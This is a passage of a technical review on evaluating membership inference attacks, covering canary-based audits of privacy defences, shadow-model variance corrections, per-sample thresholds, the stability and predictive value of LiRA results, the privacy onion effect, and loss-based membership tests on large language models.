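Aerni and colleagues used canaries to re-evaluate five defences that lack a mathematical guarantee. They tuned each defence for privacy while requiring at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also tested DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training. The TPRs below are at an FPR of 0.1%. Self-supervised learning has two rows because they tested two versions of it.

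| Defence | Test accuracy | TPR on ordinary images, standard LiRA | TPR on canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
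| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation exposed the second-most canaries of the five defences, after RelaxLoss, even though it looked the most private on ordinary images. It trains a teacher model on the private images, then trains the released student model only on synthetic images that the teacher has labeled. The student revealed most of the mislabeled canaries even though it was never trained on them. This contradicts the claim in some earlier work that the method is private because the synthetic images don't look like the originals.

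RelaxLoss shows how the loss can mislead as a privacy metric. When the average loss on a batch of samples falls below a chosen floor, the next training step pushes it back up. Members then no longer have the very low losses that the loss attack relies on. But standard LiRA still detected 74% of the canaries, because training on a canary still changed the model's output on it.

The HAMP defense hides the model's confidence. Part of it acts during training, but most of its apparent protection comes from replacing the trained model's predicted probabilities with random ones that preserve only the order of the labels. Confidence scores from such a model are mostly noise, and so are losses calculated from them. Aerni and colleagues therefore used only the predicted label. They queried the model with 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and recorded which copies it labeled correctly. A simple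 classifier, fitted to the shadow models' predictions, then converted this pattern into a membership score.

On ordinary images, the label-only attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did. On the canaries, its TPR was 28.5%, more than ten percentage points above LiRA's. When the evaluators removed HAMP's random step and ran LiRA on the model's real confidences, the TPR on the canaries more than doubled. The random step had hidden the memorization without removing it, so a stronger label-only attack might detect more of it.

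The other two defences needed different canaries because they use self-supervised learning, which first trains most of the network on images without labels. A wrong label therefore leaves almost no trace, and these models gave only 1.3% of the mislabeled canaries their assigned labels. Aerni and colleagues instead used unusual images from another dataset, ImageNet. The network learns to give altered copies of the same training image similar internal representations, so they also changed the attack to measure that similarity directly, which requires access to the model's parameters.

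SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The released model learns each sample's label only from the models that did not train on that sample. This protects a sample in isolation, but information can leak through a near-duplicate. If a mislabeled photograph has a close copy in the data, some models that train on the photograph also help to label the copy and pass on the wrong label. Mislabeled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. When the evaluators gave each canary a duplicate that was in the training data half of the time, the TPR rose to 52.7%. With the duplicates always present, it was 99.7%.

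An evaluator who used only plain mislabeled images as canaries would have thought SELENA much safer than it is. Aerni and colleagues chose their canaries by reasoning about how each defence works, and they describe finding strong canaries systematically as an open problem. A low TPR on canaries may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose weak ones.

An evaluation should also compare the defence with DP-SGD, because a defence without a guarantee should offer some other advantage. Earlier studies usually compared their defences with DP-SGD models that had much lower accuracy. At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed 2.7% of the canaries, about a tenth as many as HAMP. Its mathematical guarantee was practically meaningless at this setting, with ε above 3,000, so the evidence for its privacy comes only from attacks. At about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD also failed. All of these results come from one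 image dataset, and the ranking could differ on other data.

### When one pool of data makes samples look too exposed

The errors described so far mostly hide exposure, but shadow models can also exaggerate it. Evaluators usually draw every training set from one fixed pool, for example by taking random halves of CIFAR-10, although measuring per-sample vulnerability requires fresh data from the population each time. Two random halves share half of their samples on average, so the models trained on them are more alike than models trained on fresh data would be.

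Jälkö and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a standard result from survey sampling. If each training set contains N samples from a pool of N₊, then

measured variance ≈ true variance × f, where f = 1 − N/N₊.

A smaller variance makes the "in" and "out" distributions look further apart than they are. If both variances are multiplied by the factor f, the quantity inside Φ in the formula for a single sample's AUC grows by a factor of 1/√f. Suppose the true value of that quantity is 1, which gives an AUC of 0.84. When each training set is half of the pool, f is 0.5, so the measured value is 1/√0.5, or about 1.41, and the AUC appears to be 0.92.

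The simple correction divides the measured variances by f. An evaluator who wants a full ROC curve also has to correct the target models' scores by multiplying each score's distance from its "in" or "out" mean by 1/√f. This step uses the true membership, so it can't be part of an attack, but it is legitimate when the evaluator is only measuring how well an attack would work.

The simple correction assumes that all the variation comes from the choice of training data. Models also differ because of random starting weights and the random order of the samples, and the size of the pool doesn't affect those. Jälkö and colleagues therefore offer a second version that separates the two sources:

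measured variance = f × variance from the data + remaining variance.

The evaluator trains models at two or more values of f, the fraction of the pool used for training, and fits a line to the variance. Suppose the variance is 1.0 at f = 0.5 and 1.4 at f = 0.1. The fit then attributes 1.0 to the data and leaves a remaining variance of 0.5, so the corrected total is 1.5. The simple correction would give 2.0. If the measured AUC is 0.92, the simple correction lowers it to 0.84 and the fitted correction lowers it to about 0.88.

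A test of both corrections used 100 target samples from each of two datasets and compared the corrected results with those from much larger pools. Without a correction, the average AUC was too high, and the error grew as each training set included a larger share of the pool. Both corrections worked well for a classifier of pathology images. On a set of census records, the simple correction made the samples look too safe when the share was large, and the separated version was usually closer to the large-pool results.

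The 99.9% TPR found for one CIFAR-10 image also rests on random halves of one pool. If the image's logits were normal with equal variances and the simple correction applied in full, the TPR would fall to about 90%, still far above 4%. But the simple correction probably goes too far here, because most of the variation in these networks seems to have come from the randomness of training. Aerni and colleagues compared shadow models trained on fully resampled data with ones whose training data was fixed except for the samples under test. If most of the variation came from the data, fixing it should have made the attack much stronger, but it made almost no difference.

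Whether the smaller variance is an error also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows most of the training data does face less uncertainty, as in the game where only the target sample is unknown.

### One threshold, different false positive rates

Evaluators often pool LiRA's scores from many samples and models and set one threshold for all of them. Jälkö and colleagues proved that the false positive rate (FPR) of the pooled scores is the average of the individual samples' FPRs, which can differ widely.

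Samples A, B and C from the invented example show how this happens. Their "in" and "out" means are 0.3, 5.5 and 3.4 standard deviations apart. Suppose the evaluator calls a sample a member when its likelihood ratio is above 40, which makes the average FPR 0.1%.

| Sample | FPR, shared threshold | TPR, shared threshold | TPR at its own FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0 | about 0 | 0.3% |
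| B | 0.03% | 98% | 99% |
| C | 0.27% | 73% | 62% |
| Average | 0.1% | 57% | 54% |

The attack wrongly labels C a member almost three times as often as the stated rate, and almost never wrongly labels A. C also looks more vulnerable than it is at an FPR of 0.1%. The average TPR is too high because a shared threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false positives on the samples where they gain the most true positives. This suits an attacker who wants to find as many members as possible, but it doesn't measure each sample's exposure at a fixed FPR.

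The proposed fix is to rescale the scores before pooling them. For each sample, the evaluator takes the target model's logit, subtracts the sample's "out" mean and divides by its "out" standard deviation, then reverses the sign if the "in" mean is lower than the "out" mean. Every sample's "out" scores then follow a standard normal distribution, so one threshold gives all samples the same FPR.

Rescaling the scores assumes that the "out" logits are normal and that the shadow models estimate their mean and spread well. If the "in" and "out" variances differ, a single threshold on the rescaled scores is no longer the best possible attack, although the FPRs still match. At an FPR of 1%, Jälkö and colleagues compared pooled results with the average of separate per-sample results from 4,096 models. Ordinary pooling overestimated the average TPR, while pooling the rescaled scores came close to it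 with only 64 models. The result is still an average, so it can't reveal a single highly exposed sample.

### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues compared attacks across datasets, networks and training methods and found that the best attack depended on what they measured. The results below are for a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Balanced accuracy is accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. FNR is the false negative rate.

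| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TNR at 0.1% FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified entropy | 82.0% | 8.9% | 60.7% |
| Quantile regression | 80.5% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
| RMIA | 75.3% | 9.4% | 47.9% |
| LiRA with five shadow models | 74.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The quantile attack uses a sample's features to predict the range of losses it would have as a non-member. The attack has the second-highest accuracy in the table but identifies hardly any members at a low FPR. RMIA identifies the most members at a low FPR, though its accuracy is much lower than the quantile attack's.

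The ranking also depends on what the attacker knows. In Chen and colleagues' audit mode, the evaluator uses the true membership labels to choose the best threshold. In attack mode, the attacker estimates the threshold from shadow models. On 100 classes of ImageNet, modified entropy was more accurate than RMIA in audit mode (63.0% versus 60.6%) but less accurate in attack mode (56.1% versus 60.3%). It is therefore unfair to compare an attack that uses the labels with one that has to estimate its threshold.

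Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA identified far more CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.1% than the modified-entropy attack did. Chen and colleagues found the opposite order, but they trained only five shadow models, on data that did not overlap with the target's. Five losses are very few for estimating the mean and spread of a sample's distribution, so LiRA's poor results in their tests are weak evidence of how it performs with more shadow models. The two studies also used different networks, so the number of shadow models may not explain the whole reversal.

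A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. Against a model trained with DP-SGD, this version of LiRA had an accuracy of 52.0%, close to guessing, while modified entropy reached 70.3%. Chen and colleagues also compared two methods for "unlearning", which try to remove the influence of particular samples from a trained model, and found that which method looked better depended on the attack.

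All three measures are averages over a population, so the attack that scores best on them might miss the most exposed person. The measures help an evaluator choose among attacks, but the evaluator still has to run the chosen attack on individual samples or well-chosen canaries.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about membership privacy only if the evaluator reports:

- what the attacker can see and already knows, and whether the threshold was set using the true membership labels;
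- whether the result describes a population, a set of canaries, a single sample or a person with several records;
- the TPR and FPR for that target, with the number of non-member trials behind the FPR;
- which attacks the evaluator tried, how many shadow models they used, and how they account for the defence;
- how the evaluator chose the members and non-members, ideally by a coin flip for each sample;
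- how many times the model was retrained, what share of the data pool each training set contained, and any correction for it;
- the model's test accuracy, and the result for a DP-SGD model of similar accuracy if the claim is about a defence.

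## How stable and how reliable the label "vulnerable" is

An auditor who repeats a careful evaluation with new random seeds will get a different list of vulnerable samples. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such lists change and how often LiRA is right when it labels a sample a member.

Jebreel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the Purchase-100 shopping records and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. For each dataset and training recipe, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data, with every sample in the training data of exactly 128 models. Each model was the target once. To set the threshold as an outside attacker would, they found the threshold that gave the desired false-positive rate on each of the other 255 models and used the median. On CIFAR-10,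 they repeated the procedure 12 times with different random seeds.

### Repeating the audit

The repeated runs used 50,000 images and a ResNet-18 classifier with strong protection against overfitting. An image went on a run's list if LiRA detected it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it. The overlap between lists is the number of images on all of them divided by the number on at least one.

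At an FPR of 0.001%, the sets of images LiRA flagged in two runs overlapped by about 50% on average. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time, an overlap of 7.6%. The overlap fell to 2.5% when Jebreel and colleagues added four runs with a different architecture, different training settings or a pretrained network.

The 7.6% overlap makes the lists look more random than they are. It can only fall as runs are added, because each new run can shrink the shared list and lengthen the combined one. A typical run flagged about 1,500 images, so the 367 flagged in every run are about a quarter of one run's list.

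Some turnover would also occur even if every image's vulnerability were stable. Suppose LiRA detects an image in one of every 128 models trained on it. The chance of at least one detection in a run is about 63%, so the image would be on most runs' lists, but its chance of being on all 12 is 0.4%.

That can't be the whole explanation, because stricter lists changed too. When Jebreel and colleagues counted only images that LiRA detected in at least 64 of the 128 models, the overlap between two runs was 38%, and only 17 of 418 images qualified in all 12 runs. The threshold is a likely cause because, at an FPR of 0.001%, it depends on the one or two highest-scoring non-members. Each model has about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of an image. Across the 12 runs, the threshold typically deviated from its median by about 40% at this FPR and 12% at an FPR of 0.1%. The higher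 FPR raised the 12-run overlap to 15.2%, but it also flagged 18,132 images at least once, more than a third of the dataset.

Rankings were more stable. Jebreel and colleagues scored each image by its median log-likelihood ratio in models trained on it minus the median in models that were not. The rank correlation over all images between two runs averaged 83.5%, but the top of the ranking was less stable than the rest.

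| Images selected | In both of two runs, on average | In all 12 runs | In at least one of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% (50) | 26 | 6 | 158 |
| Top 1% (500) | 330 | 134 | 1,153 |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 4,157 | 2,633 | 7,851 |

Images that made the top 1% in one run but missed it in another usually didn't fall far. About 70% were still in the top 3% in the run where they missed it, and about 90% were in the top 6%. Only four images took first place in the 12 runs, but their scores varied greatly from run to run. One image that came first in three runs had a median score of 9 over all the runs and an average of 46, so it looked extremely exposed in some runs and much less so in others.

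Ranking the images also gave a more consistent list than a threshold did. The same 368 images ranked in the top 2.24% in all 12 runs, almost the same number as the threshold flagged every time at an FPR of 0.001%. But only 2,280 images ranked in the top 2.24% in at least one run, compared with 4,833 for the threshold.

These results come from one dataset and one main network. Every run also drew its training sets from the same 50,000 images. Jälkö and colleagues showed that this makes samples look more exposed than they would if each run used fresh data.

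### Why the most repeatable attack is a poor guide

Part of the variation comes from the attack itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, kept the target model fixed and built each of seven attacks several times with different random seeds. At a false positive rate of 10%, the sets of members that two versions of the same attack detected typically overlapped by less than 40%. The loss attack was the exception, with an overlap of 100%.

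The loss attack scores 100% on repeatability by construction. It trains no shadow models, and a fixed model always gives a sample the same loss, so applying one threshold twice must flag the same samples. This repeatability does not show that the labels are correct. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Jebreel and colleagues, a single threshold for all samples identified 0.097% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is no better than chance. The attack repeats its errors because it does not separate a sample's difficulty from its memorization. The score also does not measure whether the labels would persist after retraining, which would change the losses.

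Runs of LiRA disagree because each one estimates the "in" and "out" distributions from a new set of shadow models. Wang and colleagues used 20 shadow models, far fewer than the 256 in the larger studies, but adding more made LiRA only slightly more repeatable in their tests. This variation is measurement error, which an auditor can reduce by averaging, but averaging would not reduce the systematic error of the loss attack.

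Requiring several versions of an attack to agree made positive verdicts more reliable. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, more than 95% of the samples flagged by every version were members, for LiRA and two other attacks. But for most attacks, all versions agreed on fewer than 50 of 15,000 members when each had a false positive rate of 1%, and on fewer than ten at a rate of 0.1%.

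Different attacks also detected different members. At an FPR of 10%, most pairs of attacks overlapped by less than 10% in the members they consistently detected, and the loss attack agreed little with any other. A combination of four attacks, counting only detections that all six versions of an attack agreed on, identified 5.0% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%. The best single version identified 1.0%.

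### How the training recipe changes the result

The number of samples LiRA finds depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Jebreel and colleagues compared three training recipes. The first is the standard one from earlier LiRA experiments. The second is regularized, which means it limits overfitting by randomly altering the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout) and penalizing large parameters more strongly (weight decay). The third adds transfer learning, which takes a network already trained on a large dataset and briefly adjusts it to the new task.

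The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The TPRs are for LiRA at an FPR of 0.1%, with thresholds set using the target's true membership labels.

| Data and recipe | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularized | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularized with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
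| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, regularized | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularized with transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Purchase-100, standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, regularized | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the regularized recipe cut LiRA's TPR by almost three quarters and slightly improved accuracy. Transfer learning lowered the TPR and raised accuracy further. The transfer models used a different architecture, but that explains little of the drop, because a pretrained ResNet-18 also brought the TPR down to 0.8%.

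Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA performs poorly against models that are accurate and well regularized enough for a hospital to deploy. The averages support this, but the canary tests of Aerni and colleagues showed that some samples can be badly exposed even when average attack success is low. Jebreel and colleagues didn't test canaries, so a TPR of 0.5% doesn't show that the regularized models protected their most unusual images.

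The loss ratio is a privacy measure that takes almost no computation. Across 41 combinations of data, network and training recipe, it had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's TPR. Within CIFAR-10, the ratio and the TPR in the table fall together, but the ratio is less dependable across datasets. The standard CIFAR-10 model has seven times the ratio of the standard CIFAR-100 model but a lower TPR, and traffic signs and standard Purchase-100 have similar ratios although their TPRs differ by a factor of about 15. Dodd and colleagues found a similar result for the gap between average losses.

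A ratio near one can also mean that the model has learned almost nothing. One CIFAR-10 model trained with extreme weight decay had a ratio of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 19%. Like the TNR, the ratio describes the whole model and can't identify which samples are exposed.

### How often a positive verdict is correct

An attacker who gets the verdict "member" wants to know how likely it is to be true. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the membership prior π. Among N candidates, πN are members, and the attack flags a share of them equal to its TPR. The other (1 − π)N are non-members, and it flags a share of them equal to its FPR. Dividing the correctly flagged candidates by all the flagged ones gives

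PPV = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

An attack's PPV depends on the proportion of candidates that are members, even when the model, the attack and the ROC curve stay the same. If an attack has a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, and half of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 50 of the 5,000 members and 5 of the 5,000 non-members, so the PPV is 50/55, or 91%. If only 1% are members, it flags 1 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, and the PPV is 9%.

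Equivalently, a positive verdict multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 10 in this example. To reach a PPV of 90% from a prior of 1%, the attacker needs a ratio of 891. With a TPR of 1%, the FPR must be about 0.001%, which is why such low FPRs matter.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued for reporting PPV on the grounds that the prior is usually far below 50% when membership is sensitive. For example, the members might be patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, and the non-members might be everyone else in the city. They calculated that under a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 5, an attacker could have an advantage of up to 0.98 at an FPR of 1%. With 100 non-members for every member, about half of that attacker's positive verdicts would still be wrong.

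An attack can still identify members precisely when the prior is low, though. Jayaraman and colleagues also built an attack that flags a sample only if its loss lies between two limits and usually rises when they add a little noise to the input. The lower limit excludes the lowest losses, because a loss that close to zero is weaker evidence of membership. At its most precise setting on a set of shopping records, the attack had a PPV of 98.0% with equal numbers of members and non-members and 97.5% with ten non-members per member. The ordinary loss attack reached at most 73% with equal numbers, which by the formula would fall to about 21% at ten to one.

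The prior probability of membership also depends on what the attacker knows, not on the model. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives the example of an attacker who knows that a patient took part in one of two medical studies of different conditions, but not which one. The prior is then close to 50%, however rare both conditions are in the population.

Jebreel and colleagues measured the PPV of LiRA on CIFAR-10, using thresholds set on the other models to target an FPR of 0.001%. Each figure is the mean over the target models, followed by the standard deviation between them.

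| Recipe | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 99.5% ± 0.7 | 94.7% ± 6.1 |
| Regularized | 98.4% ± 5.3 | 90.9% ± 12.2 | 66.5% ± 34.9 |
| Regularized with transfer learning | 91.5% ± 12.4 | 70.8% ± 30.4 | 49.1% ± 44.9 |

With an intended FPR of 0.1%, the averages at a prior of 1% were only 51%, 22% and 5%.

The large spread comes from counting very rare events. On the regularized models, LiRA's average TPR was 0.224%, or about 56 of 25,000 members. If LiRA flags no non-members for a model, the measured PPV is 100% at any prior. If it flags just one, the FPR is 0.004%, and the PPV at a prior of 1% drops to about 36%. A measured PPV of 100% may therefore mean only that the test had too few non-members to produce an error.

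The average PPVs in the table can't be recomputed from average rates. For the regularized models, the average FPR of 0.033% and the average TPR give a PPV of 43% at a prior of 10%, rather than the 91% in the table. A few target models had very high FPRs, which greatly raise the average FPR, but each model counts only once in the average PPV. An attacker with a single target model can't tell whether it is one of those few.

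PPV is an average over all the flagged samples, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Replacing TPR/FPR with a sample's likelihood ratio gives the probability that that sample is a member. At a prior of 1%, this probability is 77% for the invented sample C, which has a ratio of about 330. Sample B, with a ratio of about 6 million, is almost certainly a member if the normal curves are accurate that far into their tails. For sample A, the probability stays at about 1%.

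### When other people's data changes a person's exposure

Even a perfect measurement of a sample's vulnerability applies only to the dataset used to measure it. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer deletes the most exposed samples. They scored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by LiRA's average success over 200,000 models, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and trained new models on the rest.

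Before any images were deleted, LiRA identified 1.5% of members in the full dataset at an FPR of 0.01%. Among the 45,000 images that were kept, it identified only 0.1%, so deleting the others should have lowered the TPR to that level. After retraining, however, the TPR was 0.6%, because some of the remaining images that had looked safe became vulnerable.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The smaller dataset wasn't the cause, because removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, had no such effect. They also tested whether the deletions had freed the network's capacity to memorize other images. If so, replacing the deleted images with 5,000 mislabeled images from CIFAR-100 should have restored the protection, but it didn't.

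The effect was local. Carlini and colleagues took ten images whose exposure had risen sharply and looked for the training images that had protected each one. Removing all 5,000 exposed images had raised the attacker's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase. An unusual image stands out less when the dataset contains a few like it, and without them the model has to memorize more of it. This fits the linear regression theory, where a record's leverage depends on how the other records are spread.

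Most images were less sensitive. For ten random images, the same procedure raised the average advantage from 0.34 to 0.42, and for ten of the safest, from 0.02 to 0.14. But a person's exposure can rise because other people asked a company to delete their data. An attacker who can arrange such requests could choose them to expose a particular target.

Later results suggest that the effect depends on the training method. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) removed three successive layers of outliers from image datasets and found newly vulnerable samples each time. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) looked for the effect in models trained on handwritten digits with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 10. After it filtered out a highly exposed canary, no other image was nearly as exposed as the canary had been. This comparison doesn't show whether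 any images became more exposed than they were before.

Other people's choices can affect a person's privacy risk even under a formal guarantee. Individual differential privacy lets each person choose a privacy budget, ε, where a smaller budget means stronger protection. In one common version, the training algorithm adds the same noise for everyone and protects people with small budgets by using their records less often. To keep the batches the same size, it has to use everyone else's records more often. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues showed in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) that this can raise a person's risk without violating their guarantee.

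This is possible because the usual guarantee has two parameters, ε and a small failure probability δ, which fix only one point on the curve of what an attacker can achieve. Two training procedures can share that point and differ everywhere else. Kaiser and colleagues calculated that, in one typical setup, the best possible attacker's advantage against people with ε = 8 ranges from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the privacy budgets everyone else chooses.

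A group of participants could therefore collude against someone by choosing very small budgets for themselves. Kaiser and colleagues tested the most powerful form of this attack, in which one party controls every budget except the target's, on credit card records with 1,000 targets. They kept each target's budget at ε = 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to as little as 4. The gap between the "in" and "out" distributions, divided by the sum of their spreads, grew for 62% of the targets, by up to 0.5. For normal distributions with equal spreads, a rise from 0 to 0.5 increases a target's AUC from 0.50 to 0.76.

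The 62% is the share of people whose risk rose, not the share whose membership an attacker discovered. Kaiser and colleagues expect the effect of colluders to grow with the colluders' share of the data, but they didn't run a separate test with a smaller group. They also chose an extremely small δ to make the effect easier to measure. Another version of individual differential privacy largely avoided the problem. It limits the size of each person's contribution instead of how often the algorithm uses their data.

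### Which decisions can rest on rankings and averages

An image's average exposure is stable when the dataset and training procedure are fixed. Carlini and colleagues calculated LiRA's success on every CIFAR-10 image over 100,000 models and then over another 100,000. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same. Much of the instability in smaller audits therefore probably comes from using too few models and an extreme threshold.

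No developer will train 100,000 copies of a large model, but some decisions, such as choosing between training recipes, need much less precision. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's TPR varied between target models by about 0.6 percentage points under the standard recipe and 0.7 under the regularized one, while the two recipes' averages differed by 7.5 points.

A developer can also use a ranking to choose a broad set of records to check for wrong labels or protect more strongly. Two runs shared 83% of the images in their top 10%, but only about half of those in their top 0.1%. Averaging scores over several runs should make a shorter list more reliable. Researchers testing a faster score should also use repeated runs, because errors in the "vulnerable" labels can hide how well the score works, as they did for the final loss in Pollock and colleagues' experiments.

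Deleting the top-ranked samples is riskier because it changes the exposure of those that remain. A developer who deletes them should retrain the model and repeat the audit before release.

Neither a ranking nor an average justifies telling one person that a released model is safe for them. Jebreel and colleagues point out that a fixed, deployed model can still carry risk when results vary between runs. An attacker needs only the released model, and if it reveals that a patient's record was in the training data, the patient is exposed even if another training run might not have revealed it.

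## Loss-based membership tests on large language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss there is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss of a whole text is the average over its T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the text's loss is their average, 1.07. Many studies report *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.9. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss rank texts in the same order, so the loss attack can use either.

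### Why text loss is a weak sign of membership

Texts made up of common phrases are easy samples. A model predicts a standard software licence well whether or not it trained on one particular copy. Dodd and colleagues suggested that near-duplicates and averaging over tokens also weakened the signal in their GPT-2 models. If 50 websites publish the same news story and the training data contains 49 of the copies, the fiftieth is a non-member, even though the model has trained on nearly all of its content.

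Suppose that training on a 500-token medical letter lowers the loss by 2 on each of the five tokens in the patient's name and leaves the other tokens' losses unchanged. The letter's average loss falls by only 0.02, and the average losses of two ordinary letters can easily differ by many times that amount.

Developers also usually train a large language model for about one pass over its data, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the loss-trace experiments trained for 100 passes. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia et al., 2024) cites an earlier theorem showing that, in a simplified model, the accuracy of any membership inference attack approaches 50% as the training set grows.

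Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. Duan and colleagues attributed this to training on large datasets with few passes over them, and to the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members.

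The loss works much better on models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), the loss attack on Qwen-3-0.6B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on clinical notes had an AUC of 0.81 with one random seed and 0.74 with each of two others. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records therefore has more reason to worry than the results on the Pile suggest.

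### When members and non-members differ

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers who test a released model often have to guess which texts are members. They commonly treat texts from before the model's data cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Attacks tested this way have reached AUCs of about 0.8.

However, the two groups also differ in date. Newer texts mention newer events and use newer vocabulary, so a program can separate them from older ones without querying the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such "blind" classifiers, which outperformed the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks. An attack with an AUC of 0.8 on such a benchmark may therefore have detected only the difference in dates.

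Maini and colleagues also found that Min-K%, a popular attack that averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, distinguished texts by time period rather than by membership. They tried several attacks on 20 parts of the Pile, and none worked on all of them. In *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) likewise found that attacks often did little better than guessing in controlled tests.

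Date-based tests are still used. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses BookMIA, whose non-members come from books published after 2023. It also uses a harder benchmark that pairs older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia article to reduce the difference between members and non-members.

Open training data allows a cleaner comparison between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses the Pythia models, whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator tests one checkpoint, treating texts the model trained on before it as members and texts from after it as non-members. The two groups come from the same distribution because the data was shuffled.

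### A coin flip inside a real training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) decided by coin flip what a model would train on. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and training recipe. The model first trains on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training.

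Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the chunks with their own documents. They had prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert and which to hold out. For comparison, they used the model from the institute's original run, which had trained on neither document in any pair.

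The main results cover 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. Banaei and colleagues searched the earlier training data for overlaps, then inserted one document from each pair into training once and held out the other. Even a single pass lowered the inserted document's loss by an average of 0.022 more than its partner's. The inserted document's loss fell more in 85% of pairs.

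The loss attack could hardly use that trace. The table compares it with other scores.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses (zlib ratio) | 0.517 |
| Min-K% | 0.527 |
| Min-K%++, which also adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each token | 0.559 |
| Loss minus the loss before mid-training | 0.603 |
| Loss minus the loss of a model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 |
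| Loss minus the loss of the original run | 0.767 |

The first four scores need only the target model, and they mostly measure how difficult each document is. When Banaei and colleagues matched members and non-members on difficulty, the scores could barely distinguish the two groups. Subtracting another model's loss helps because it removes much of the effect of difficulty, and it helps more when the comparison model's training is more similar to the target's.

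Even the best comparison detected only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and 0.2% at an FPR of 0.1%. This was partly because it used one threshold for all documents. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, at an FPR of 1%, it detected 52% of members among StackExchange posts but only 5.5% among full arXiv papers.

Unlike LiRA's shadow models, the single comparison model cannot show how much each document's loss varies between training runs. It was also trained without any of the inserted documents, not just without the one under test. Training on the others changed the losses of held-out documents by different amounts, which added noise. An attacker with many closely matched shadow models might therefore do better.

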